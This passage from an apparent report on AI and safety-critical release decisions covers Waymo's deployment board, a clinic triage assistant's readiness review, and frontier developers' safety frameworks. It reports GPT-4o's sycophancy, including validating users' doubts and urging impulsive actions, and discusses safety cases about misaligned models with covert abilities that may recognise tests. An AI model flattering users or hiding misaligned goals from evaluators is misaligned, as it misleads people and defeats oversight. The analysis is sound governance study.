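Some of these criteria concern how the car drives, while others, such as risk management, concern whether staff have done their work. Waymo predicts collisions using both actual and simulated ones. When a test driver takes over, engineers simulate what would have happened if the driver had not. This lets them learn from dangerous moments without waiting for crashes, though the accuracy of the prediction depends on the accuracy of the simulation.

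#### Who decides

Each evaluation method has an owner, a technical expert who proposes targets for it and later reports on how the new release performed. A steering committee of senior technical leaders and managers reviews these reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board approves or refuses the release and is accountable for the decision. In 2020 the board consisted of executives from the safety, engineering and product teams.

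The same three tiers also set the targets, or reconfirm existing ones, before each evaluation cycle, so that the board commits to them before it sees the results. The company usually treats a new method as background information at first and makes it a formal criterion only after it has proved useful. This precaution is sensible because a badly designed test could block good releases or give false assurance.

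#### Conflicts between criteria

The criteria can conflict. A car that stopped at every ambiguous object would probably have fewer collisions, but it would block traffic and strand its passengers. Waymo does not formally rank the twelve criteria. Favarò and colleagues write that a single failed indicator seldom makes the overall risk unreasonable, although single events have blocked whole deployments. The committee and the board weigh the results together and may give more weight to better-established criteria.

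Weighing the results together is reasonable when the methods overlap and each has known weaknesses. But it also lets the board approve a system despite a bad result if several others are good. A fleet could have fewer crashes overall than human drivers and still injure more cyclists. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk for Automated Vehicle Safety* objects to judging vehicles by net risk and includes legal and ethical issues in deciding whether a vehicle is safe enough. Waymo agrees that totals are insufficient and examines results for vulnerable road users separately. Outsiders still can't tell whether a poor result for cyclists would stop a release with a good average. The clinic's plan is stricter because each condition must be met separately, so friendly drafts can't compensate for missed heart attacks. A company with twelve criteria could at least decide beforehand which failures good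 results elsewhere can't offset.

#### Treatment of residual risk

Waymo's board decides whether and how to release a version. It can exclude conditions in which the company has less confidence, such as dense fog. It can introduce the version gradually across the fleet while staff check whether the cars perform as predicted. It can also limit the total mileage and divide it among cities, so a city with more uncertain weather gets fewer miles.

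A mileage limit works by reducing exposure. Suppose a new version causes one serious injury per five million miles. If the board allows 500,000 miles before the next review, it can expect 0.1 injuries. The limit reduces the total harm if the version is worse than predicted, but it doesn't make any single journey safer. Early passengers take a greater risk than later ones if the company fixes problems in between.

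### Outside assessment of Waymo

All this is Waymo's description of its own process. The 2025 paper omits the targets and says that the twelve criteria alone are not sufficient, because a company also needs suitable staff, tools and procedures. A journal version, *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favaro, 2026), proposes the criteria to standards bodies and regulators. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to establish readiness.

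Independent evidence is limited. Koopman (2024), a specialist in the safety of autonomous vehicles, listed the lack of required independent technical oversight as one of the industry's ethical problems. He called on companies to state their release criteria in advance and track the results. Waymo has since published its criteria but not its targets, so it has only partly met the first request. In October 2025, someone on a mailing list for safety specialists asked whether Waymo had a public safety case that outsiders had verified. Ladkin (2025), in *Waymo cars coming to London*, replied that he didn't know.

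A month later, Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had audited its safety case programme. The auditors read policy documents and interviewed staff to check whether the policies were being followed. According to Waymo, they found that the programme adhered to an industry consortium's guidance and met an international standard for assurance cases. This is useful evidence that the process exists outside the company's publications. But the announcement comes from Waymo and covers how it manages safety cases, not whether the auditors judged any particular release safe enough.

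### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it agreed with users too readily. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says that the model validated people's doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and acknowledges that such behaviour can endanger users' mental health.

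OpenAI had several signals before the launch:

- Its standard tests, including those of behaviour, generally gave good results.
- In an A/B test, which compares a new version with the old one, the small group of users who tried the update liked it.
- Some expert testers thought that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy.
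- Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but no test in the launch process measured it.

The figures and the testers' impressions conflicted, and the company launched the update because users had responded well. It now says this was the wrong decision.

The account suggests that the figures outweighed the testers' unease partly because that unease had no formal role in the decision. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but used those results more to track progress than to stop a release. A tester who felt something was wrong therefore had no criterion to cite for blocking the launch.

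The other is that the A/B test probably shared a flaw with the training. The update had added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The A/B test used the same kind of ratings, so a model that had learned to please users did well on it. The developers of the American healthcare model made a similar mistake when they used the cost of treatment as a measure of illness. Running the same A/B test with ten times as many users would have measured their approval more precisely, but it would still not have shown whether the model was sycophantic.

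OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Reverting a model is much easier than recalling a car, but someone who acted on bad advice that weekend could not undo it so easily. A slower rollout, like Waymo's, would have exposed fewer people, but only if the staff monitoring it had looked for the right problem. The A/B test was itself a small release, and it didn't reveal the sycophancy.

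The company then changed its launch rules. It promised to block launches over hallucination, deception, unreliability or personality problems, even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It added tests for sycophancy, gave hands-on testing more weight, and planned to let volunteers try some models before release. It also concluded that no launch is really small, and promised to announce even minor updates along with their known limitations.

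These are the right changes because they give testers' judgement a formal place in the decision. However, it is unclear from the account who decides whether an impression is serious enough to block a launch, and a manager under pressure could still dismiss it as a matter of taste. An organisation can make dismissal harder by requiring that, if an experienced tester objects, the release waits until someone has turned the objection into a test and run it. At OpenAI, that might have meant giving the old and new models several hundred messages from people with bad plans and counting how often each model encouraged the plan. Such a test might take a few days, a modest delay for a product with 500 million users.

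### The readiness review and its record

At the clinic's readiness review, the board records whether each result meets its criterion before discussing the results as a whole, so that enthusiasm for the product can't lead it to excuse a failure. The safety nurse presents the doubts before the project manager makes a recommendation. The board also asks each person present for the best reason to refuse release, because staff may not mention a vague worry unless asked.

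The board then records its decision on one page, shown below. The most important entry may be the expiry date. The project manager has to bring new evidence by that date, or the assistant returns to limited use. Without an expiry date, the approval would last until somebody objected. The board chose a date before the flu season because it has no evidence from an outbreak.

| Entry | Record of the clinic's board, 12 May |
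|---|---|
| Decision | Go with conditions: full use of the assistant, version 3.2 only |
| Evidence | Every criterion met. In two trials, the assistant missed 7 of 2,020 urgent messages. Longest wait in the urgent queue: 26 minutes. Safety case and list of doubts attached |
| Residual risk | Excluding Polish messages, about 29 missed urgent messages a year, and possibly as many as 66. Receptionists would miss about 263. Nurses should find most of the assistant's misses within two hours |
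| Doubts accepted | No evidence from nights, weekends or flu outbreaks. Nurses may overlook as many as one unsafe draft in ten |
| Dissent | One doctor wants to wait until the clinic has tested the assistant in a flu outbreak. The board's answer: waiting would prolong a service that misses more emergencies, and this approval ends before the flu season |
| Condition on Polish messages | Receptionists continue to sort them until the assistant passes a new test: at most two misses in 313 urgent Polish messages, one attempt only |
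| Condition on hours | Weekday daytime only for the first four weeks. Evenings, nights and weekends follow if no urgent message has waited more than 30 minutes |
| Condition on drafts | The head of nursing repeats the drill with 200 drafts, without warning the nurses, by 30 June. If they miss more than four, the clinic switches the drafting function off |
| Suspension | The safety nurse suspends use at once after a serious injury, a wait of more than 30 minutes in the urgent queue, or signs that the miss rate has passed the limit |
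| Accepting authority | The board; signed by its chair. The safety nurse agrees, subject to the conditions |
| Risk owner | Project manager |
| Expiry | 30 September, or any change to the model that produces the labels, whichever comes first. To renew, the board needs the results of all three conditions and a plan for receptionists to sort every message as well during the next outbreak |

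## Deciding on general-purpose models

The clinic's supplier pays a developer for access to the general-purpose language model inside the assistant. The developer also sells access to banks, schools, games studios and thousands of other customers. It had to decide whether to release the model, but it has probably never heard of the clinic. It could not have run a silent trial there or asked the nurses how many messages they can read in an hour.

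### Why the usual method strains

The clinic's safety case supports a claim about one use. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, so its developer has no representative sample to test it on and no existing service to compare it with. Average performance across all its customers' products could rise even if one of those products began to miss more heart attacks.

Developers also learn what a model can do only after they have trained it. Engineers who design an insulin pump decide its functions, but AI developers choose the data, model size and training method, then test the model to find out which abilities it has picked up. Passing a test shows that the model has an ability, but failing one does not rule the ability out, because a customer may later get more out of the same model with better instructions or extra tools.

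Much of the harm also depends on products that other people build. The clinic's twelve-hour queue came from false alarms, a shortage of nurses and a rule about which messages to read first. The model's developer has some influence over the false alarms but none over the staffing or the rule.

So the developer has to analyse what it controls and pass on what deployers need for their own analysis.

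| Subject | What the developer can examine | What the deployer needs or must do |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Whether the model could help someone build a weapon or break into a network | Watch for misuse of its own product |
| Internal use | What the model could damage when it works on the developer's own code and computers | Nothing, unless it gives the model similar access |
| Safeguards | How reliably filters stop dangerous requests | Learn whether the filters also block legitimate questions, such as one about an overdose |
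| Weaknesses | Which languages and subjects the model handles badly | Test the product on its own cases |
| Updates | What has changed since the last version | Receive notice, keep the old version for a while and repeat its tests |

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the models' capabilities and limitations for companies that build on them. The supplier might learn from this documentation that the model is weaker in Polish. But the documentation cannot show what share of urgent Polish messages the assistant will miss, so the clinic still needs to run its trial.

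### Capability thresholds

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, now largely ask what a model could enable someone to do, or what it could do by itself, instead of whether it is safe for its use. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards or a new decision. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model reaches one threshold if it could significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical or biological weapons. It reaches a higher one if it could replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded weapons team would otherwise have to recruit.

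Capability thresholds let a company act before anyone has been hurt, which matters when the first accident could be a pandemic. But the likelihood of harm also depends on who has access, how many of them want to do damage and how well the safeguards work.

The table compares three companies' latest frameworks, including Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the oldest, but OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that it remains the foundation of the company's approach, and published a second document that relates it to Californian and European law.

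| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and for automated research | "High" and "Critical" levels in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement | Critical Capability Levels, with additional Tracked Capability Levels in some domains |
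| Evidence | A risk report every three to six months; a separate analysis when a new public model is significantly more capable | A report on capabilities and a report on safeguards | Early-warning tests, a risk assessment and a safety case |
| Decision-maker | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group; a board committee oversees them | An internal governance body |
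| Outside review | Compulsory for a heavily redacted report on a model past the automated research threshold, or if the company's trust requests it | At the company's discretion | "Where required or appropriate" |
| Power to pause | May pause at any time; promises to delay only in two situations that depend on competitors | Holds back release at "High" until safeguards suffice; halts development at "Critical" until it has specified adequate ones | No broad release until the body approves the safety case |

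(A misaligned system is one that pursues goals its developer did not intend.)

All three leave the decision to the company. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, welcomes the tracked levels and a stronger security standard but finds the new governance section thin. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises OpenAI for not specifying how sure it must be that its safeguards work. Without that, the people who approve a release have no criterion for deciding whether the listed safeguards are acceptable.

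#### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. The company dropped this commitment in February 2026. It now argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

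Anthropic has replaced the old promise with two conditional ones. It will delay as needed if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will also delay if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic cannot yet make an equally strong case. Neither promise applies to a close race against a careless rival, which is the situation the company expects and the one in which managers are under most pressure. Anthropic (2026) has clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but this does not oblige it to pause, so staff who wanted a delay could not use it to require one.

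The argument about competitors has some merit, but any company can make it, and if they all do, none will stop. OpenAI has a similar clause. According to The Decoder, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as the overall level of risk does not rise.

Anthropic has one good control on this reasoning. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on other companies' models being dangerous too, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer cannot approve the risk report alone. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's mission, must also explicitly approve it. As with the American military's risk levels, a decision with a weaker justification needs approval from a higher authority.

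#### Reports that arrive after the decision

Anthropic publishes risk reports on a regular schedule rather than with each release. For a model that it uses only internally, the company publishes an analysis within 30 days of determining that the model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones. The next risk report discusses whether decisions to use such models internally still look reasonable, but by then the model may have been writing the company's code for months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on a review before internal deployment. That review matters more to the decision to use a model internally than the public report does.

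### The threshold Anthropic met on expectations

Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how hard it can be to tell when a company has crossed one. The company counts it as met in either of two cases. One is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress, for which three things must hold:

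- Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest extended rate it has seen without such help.
- It is plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for much of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

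"Twice the rate" means two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate would make that an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

The company has revised this definition twice since February. In July it specified that steady progress would not count, even if it would have been far slower without AI. The change has a rationale, because the threshold is meant to detect a self-reinforcing process. But the company was still revising the definition a few months before the threshold was crossed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects any frontier company that crosses a threshold harmlessly to modify it or find another way to ignore the event. He would prefer companies to honour thresholds even when they think a case should not count.

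#### What the evaluator found

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, has examined Anthropic's evidence several times. In May, METR (2026) judged that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about this risk. One reason was that the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions.

In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its progress by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the private version of the report as adding that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private report. METR's evaluators agreed in their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought that those models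 might already have crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that they had not.

METR also published a broader study on 5 November. A small team had spent 11 weeks on it, reviewing data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, summarises the results:

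- Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.
- Depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, the factor lies between 1.1 and 2.9. It falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models.
- METR's tentative estimate is that help from AI explains about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

A range from 1.1 to 2.9 is too wide to show whether a company has passed a limit of 2. When the clinic's estimated range for missed messages extends past its limit, the board can hold the release and collect more data. Anthropic cannot do the same without continuing the research that the threshold concerns. The measurements may not improve either. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are becoming harder to measure.

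#### The decision of 10 November

On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. According to Zinner, it based this on its expectations for future models and the general pace of its progress, not on results from its current models. The day before, it had written in the documentation for its new model, Mythos 5.2, that it did not think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

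Acting on expectations is right because benchmarks measure only models that already exist. By the time they show an acceleration, the research behind it is months old. Anthropic admitted in the same filing that it had identified such an acceleration only afterwards. The clinic's board likewise ended its approval before the flu season instead of waiting for an outbreak.

But an expectation is harder to check. As Zinner points out, the filing does not identify the future models, the expected acceleration or the date. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, including forecasts for future models. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. This concern is legitimate, but the redactions leave the public with the conclusion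 and little of the evidence for it.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues from METR's public findings that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold on observation alone. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and writes in a personal capacity. She reasons that if the pace of AI progress has doubled while computing power is growing no faster than before, algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. Research needs both labour and experiments, and in a simple model that weights them equally, labour has to rise by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Further gains also become harder to find, so she puts the present increase in labour at around tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12.

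These rough numbers suggest that the limit of 2 gives a late warning, since researchers could be working several times as fast while overall progress stays below it. The policy mentions that earlier and more easily measured thresholds might be sensible, and a company that wants time to prepare should add some.

#### What meeting the threshold changes

The policy does not require Anthropic to stop. Anthropic plans to pursue ambitious security research, keep logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models, test its models' goals systematically, and improve its attacks on its own safeguards. It also recommends that every developer at this level make a strong argument that neither states nor malicious employees could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe, but says it "cannot commit" to following this recommendation unilaterally.

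A heavily redacted risk report must have outside review if it covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the automated research threshold. In November the company had met the threshold but did not consider that its newest released model had crossed it, so it is unclear whether any existing model counts as highly capable. An organisation that lets expectations trigger a threshold should specify which models and decisions this affects.

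### Evaluators inside the company

METR could dispute the figure of "less than 2" only because it had seen the private report. Anthropic has since gone further, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff now have access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station in banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced OpenAI's agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication.

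Embedded evaluators can see how a company makes a decision, whereas a visiting tester usually sees only the model. However, embedded evaluators still cannot stop a release. METR has only its right to publish, without the regulatory powers that support a bank examiner.

The rules on who may review Anthropic's risk reports are fairly strict. A reviewing organisation may have no financial interest in the company, its individual reviewers may have no close personal relationships there, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice. The rules on timing are weaker. Reviewers receive the report within a week of its submission to the board and have 30 days to comment, so their findings may arrive after the chief executive has approved it. Anthropic says it is working towards having the review finished before the board and the trust consider the report. The US Department of Defense already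 aims to complete reviews before decision-makers meet.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) for legislation that would require embedded evaluators, along with risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on the speed of self-improvement and a managed pace for the whole frontier. He still considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

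### Rules at the point of release

Governments have based their rules partly on the companies' frameworks. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act as laws that used such frameworks as a foundation.

#### The European code

The AI Act places separate duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning risks large enough to affect the whole European market. Developers can show that they comply by signing the Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter comes closest to a rule for the release decision. Signatories must identify the systemic risks, define in advance what would make each acceptable, and proceed with development, release or use only if they find the risks acceptable. Otherwise they must take measures, which can include restricting or withdrawing the model. They must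 also assign responsibility for each risk and send the EU's AI Office a report on the model. They must use independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified.

The signatories write the criteria, as with the draft standard for high-risk systems. But they have to show them to a public authority, which the other voluntary frameworks do not require.

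#### Three American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, so the law treats extensive internal use as a decision point too. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that what counts as a violation is legally unclear.

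When the law penalises broken promises, it gives companies a reason to make vague ones, unless customers, investors or regulators penalise vagueness. A promise to "consider appropriate measures" is much harder to break than a promise to stop at a measured threshold.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An annual audit will come too late to affect most releases, but it can show whether a company follows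 its own procedure.

#### Federal access before release

A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement. But that month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice.

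The federal government is the only American body that has stopped a model's release. But it has not published criteria that developers could design a model to meet, so its power to stop releases is a poor substitute for an acceptance criterion.

In September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

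### How the frameworks score

Several laws now rely on company frameworks, so it matters how much those frameworks commit companies to doing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 of them in December 2025. The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published a score, supporting quotations and their reasons for each company on each criterion.

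Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8; the median was 18. Companies could improve a good deal by adopting practices that others already use. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where such a company would score 75 per cent against a median of 20.

In risk analysis, by contrast, a company that combined the best practices of every company would still score only 39 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it tolerates, and most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most also scored close to zero on looking for unidentified risks, a serious weakness for models whose abilities emerge in training.

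The scores have limits besides the possible gap between a framework and actual practice. The researchers checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and they acknowledge that scoring involves judgement. They took their criteria from their own organisation's proposal, so a company with a different but sound approach would lose marks. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since replaced their frameworks. The scores are best read as a list of gaps in the frameworks, and small differences between companies mean little.

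### Carrying over industrial risk management

Those criteria are based on *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). The framework starts with the step on which the companies score worst, stating how much risk is tolerable. The developer should preferably state this as a probability and a severity per unit of time. If severity is hard to express in numbers, the developer can describe a scenario and put a probability on it, such as a chance of at most 10 per cent a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

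The developer then turns this tolerance into pairs of measurable thresholds. A *key risk indicator*, such as the model's results on a set of hacking tasks, measures how dangerous the model could be. A *key control indicator* measures how well the safeguards work. If the model reaches the threshold on the first, the safeguards must reach the paired threshold on the second.

Suppose a developer tolerates one serious cyberattack in 50 years that would not have happened without its model. Suppose also that experts estimate that a model with a certain test result, and no safeguards, would lead to one such attack every five years. The safeguards must then prevent at least nine in ten of these attacks. If the next model would lead to an attack every two and a half years, they must prevent at least 19 in 20. If tests show that the safeguards prevent only eight in ten, Campos and colleagues would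 pause development until the safeguards improve.

This closes a gap in the companies' thresholds by linking an ability to the required strength of safeguards, and both to a stated risk. It also helps a developer decide whether to start a large training run, because the developer can set the tolerance, model the risks and predict the necessary safeguards before training. Only the measurements and an open-ended search for surprises have to wait until the model exists. A delay before training is less disruptive than one after the launch date has been announced to customers.

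The experts' estimate is the weak part. In the example, if the unprotected model would really lead to two attacks a year, the safeguards would have to prevent 99 in 100 attacks, and the developer would discover the mistake only through attacks. Campos and colleagues suggest structured surveys of experts, who might judge which tasks a model must be able to do to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malicious software into a large company by 10 percentage points. A threshold set this way is better than one with no connection to harm, but it still relies on a guess about something that has rarely happened. A developer should report the range of the experts' answers and choose safeguards based on the pessimistic end of that range.

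Campos and colleagues also think that regulators should set the risk tolerance through a democratic process. In aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration limits catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours. Until AI has a comparable regulator, Campos and colleagues want developers to consult the public and publish the tolerance they choose.

### Safety cases for frontier models

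A developer that cannot measure a risk well can still argue in a safety case that the risk is acceptable. Developers of frontier models commonly argue that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it had the ability, or that the model is unlikely to attempt harm. The first argument is usually the simplest, but it no longer holds once models become capable enough. The developer then has to rely on safeguards and on evidence about the model's goals, both of which are harder to test.

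Anthropic's August risk report contains an argument of this kind about misaligned models. Three of its eight main claims are that the covered models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that unnoticed severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", and that catastrophic harm from such misalignment is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. The report also lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

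Laying out the claims lets a critic challenge each one, but phrases such as "very unlikely" can mean a wide range of probabilities. One reader might take "very unlikely" as 1 per cent and "somewhat likely" as 70 per cent, so that the misalignment exists and nothing mitigates the harm in 0.3 per cent of cases. Another might take them as 5 and 55 per cent, which gives 2.25 per cent, over seven times as much. An executive who signs such a report should know which probabilities the writers meant.

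### The objection that developers have lowered the standard

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, object to how developers use the language of safety engineering. In *Safety Co-option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they note that the first risk analyses for nuclear systems established limits that society accepted, and that engineers still judge safety-critical and defence systems against such limits. No democratic process has produced equivalent limits for AI. They argue that AI companies and some AI safety organisations have instead set their own risk tolerances, justifying them with speculative existential risks and a supposed arms race.

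They call the result "safety revisionism", meaning that developers replace established methods and terms with ill-defined, less strict alternatives. They worry most about the military, where they fear general-purpose models will enter systems that would otherwise have had to meet strict assurance standards. They want the models to meet those standards too.

The frameworks give Khlaaf and West some support. An internal body approves Google DeepMind's safety cases, whereas a nuclear operator has to convince a regulator with its own. Anthropic argues that a pause would let careless rivals set the pace, which is the kind of reasoning from competition that Khlaaf and West warn about.

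Defenders of the frameworks can reply that the old methods assume things that general-purpose models lack, such as a defined use and a record of past failures. Nobody has failure rates for a model that helps to design a virus. The SaferAI researchers add that other industries learned from accidents over decades, and that some AI harms could be too large or irreversible to learn from in this way. They think low scores may be natural in such a young field. On this view, capability thresholds address a new problem and do not lower a standard, because there was no earlier standard for it.

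This reply works for biological weapons and automated research, but not where a general-purpose model enters a field that already has a standard. A patient with pressure in his chest is in the same danger whether a general-purpose model or a purpose-built program sorts his message, so the same limit on missed emergencies should apply to both. If the developer cannot supply the evidence, the supplier has to produce it, and if neither can, the clinic should not switch the product on.

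The two sides disagree less about who should decide than their tone suggests. Anthropic says in its policy that governance by third parties, who would judge whether a developer's safety arguments are adequate, is probably the best way to implement its recommendations. Campos and colleagues want regulators to set the tolerance. The two sides still disagree about what developers may do until such bodies exist. Khlaaf and West's argument implies that a model without an agreed limit should not be used in safety-critical work in the meantime, whereas the companies' frameworks let them proceed under limits they have written themselves.

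## Changes, monitoring and incidents after release

The clinic's board approved version 3.2 of the assistant in May, based on results from January to April. By the autumn, the patients, the staffing and the software may all have changed. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, argue that risk changes over time, so developers can't establish it just once. They propose a statistical model that continually re-estimates risk from a system's behaviour. The model attributes risk to data, hardware and the AI model itself, which they call a first approximation. It leaves out the human oversight that the clinic depends on.

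### Assumptions with limits

The clinic can use a simpler method and write down, for each assumption behind the approval, what to monitor, the limit, who is responsible, and what that person will do once the limit is passed.

| Assumption | What to watch | Limit | Owner | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages resemble those in the trials | Urgent messages that nurses find in the routine queue | Five in a week | Safety nurse | Suspend the labels; receptionists sort |
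| Nurses check the routine queue on every shift | Late checks, counted separately for nights and weekends | Two in one shift | Head of nursing | Add a nurse, or suspend the labels for that shift |
| The head of nursing has somebody to assign | The standby rota | A shift with nobody on standby | Head of nursing | Receptionists sort during that shift |
| There is no flu outbreak | Messages that mention fever or a cough | Twice the usual number for two days | Head of nursing | Receptionists sort every message as well |
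| The software is version 3.2 | The version number in the log | Any other number | Project manager | Restore version 3.2 |

A gap in the standby rota is the earliest warning, because it is visible days before any patient has to wait. The owner can carry out each response without asking permission. Discussing the problem at the next meeting would not count as a response, because the assistant would keep running in the meantime.

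The clinic cannot check every assumption from its logs. The software can record that a nurse opened a draft, but not whether the nurse read it carefully, so the clinic still relies on the head of nursing's unannounced drills to test this.

### Which changes need a fresh decision

A change needs a new decision if it could make an assumption in the safety case false or weaken the evidence for one of its claims. The team can make other changes without a new decision and log them. Lowering the threshold for "urgent", for example, needs a new decision because it lengthens the urgent queue, even though it should also reduce missed emergencies.

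A change outside the software can also require the board to reassess the risk. If the nearest hospital closed its emergency department at night, patients would have to travel further, so they could not safely wait as long for an answer. The board would then have to reconsider the 30-minute limit.

#### Substantial modification in the EU

The EU AI Act has a similar test for high-risk systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 3*, a change after release is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. Under the European Commission's *Recital 128*, the modified system counts as new and needs a new assessment. However, Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, points to the EU's general guide to product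 rules, which lets companies reuse tests of anything the change did not affect.

Whoever makes a substantial modification becomes the provider of the modified system. If the clinic retrained the assistant to decide which patients get an appointment, the clinic could take on the supplier's duties. The European Union's Digital Omnibus specifies the help the original provider must then give, including technical documentation, information on known failure modes and access for testing.

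Routine updates are harder to classify. Schnurr imagines a retailer whose recruitment software ranks applicants for entry-level jobs, and asks about four changes:

- The retailer uses it for every job it advertises.
- It retrains the model on the last 12 months of applications, which slightly shifts accuracy between demographic groups.
- It changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off in the vendor's settings menu.
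- The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one.

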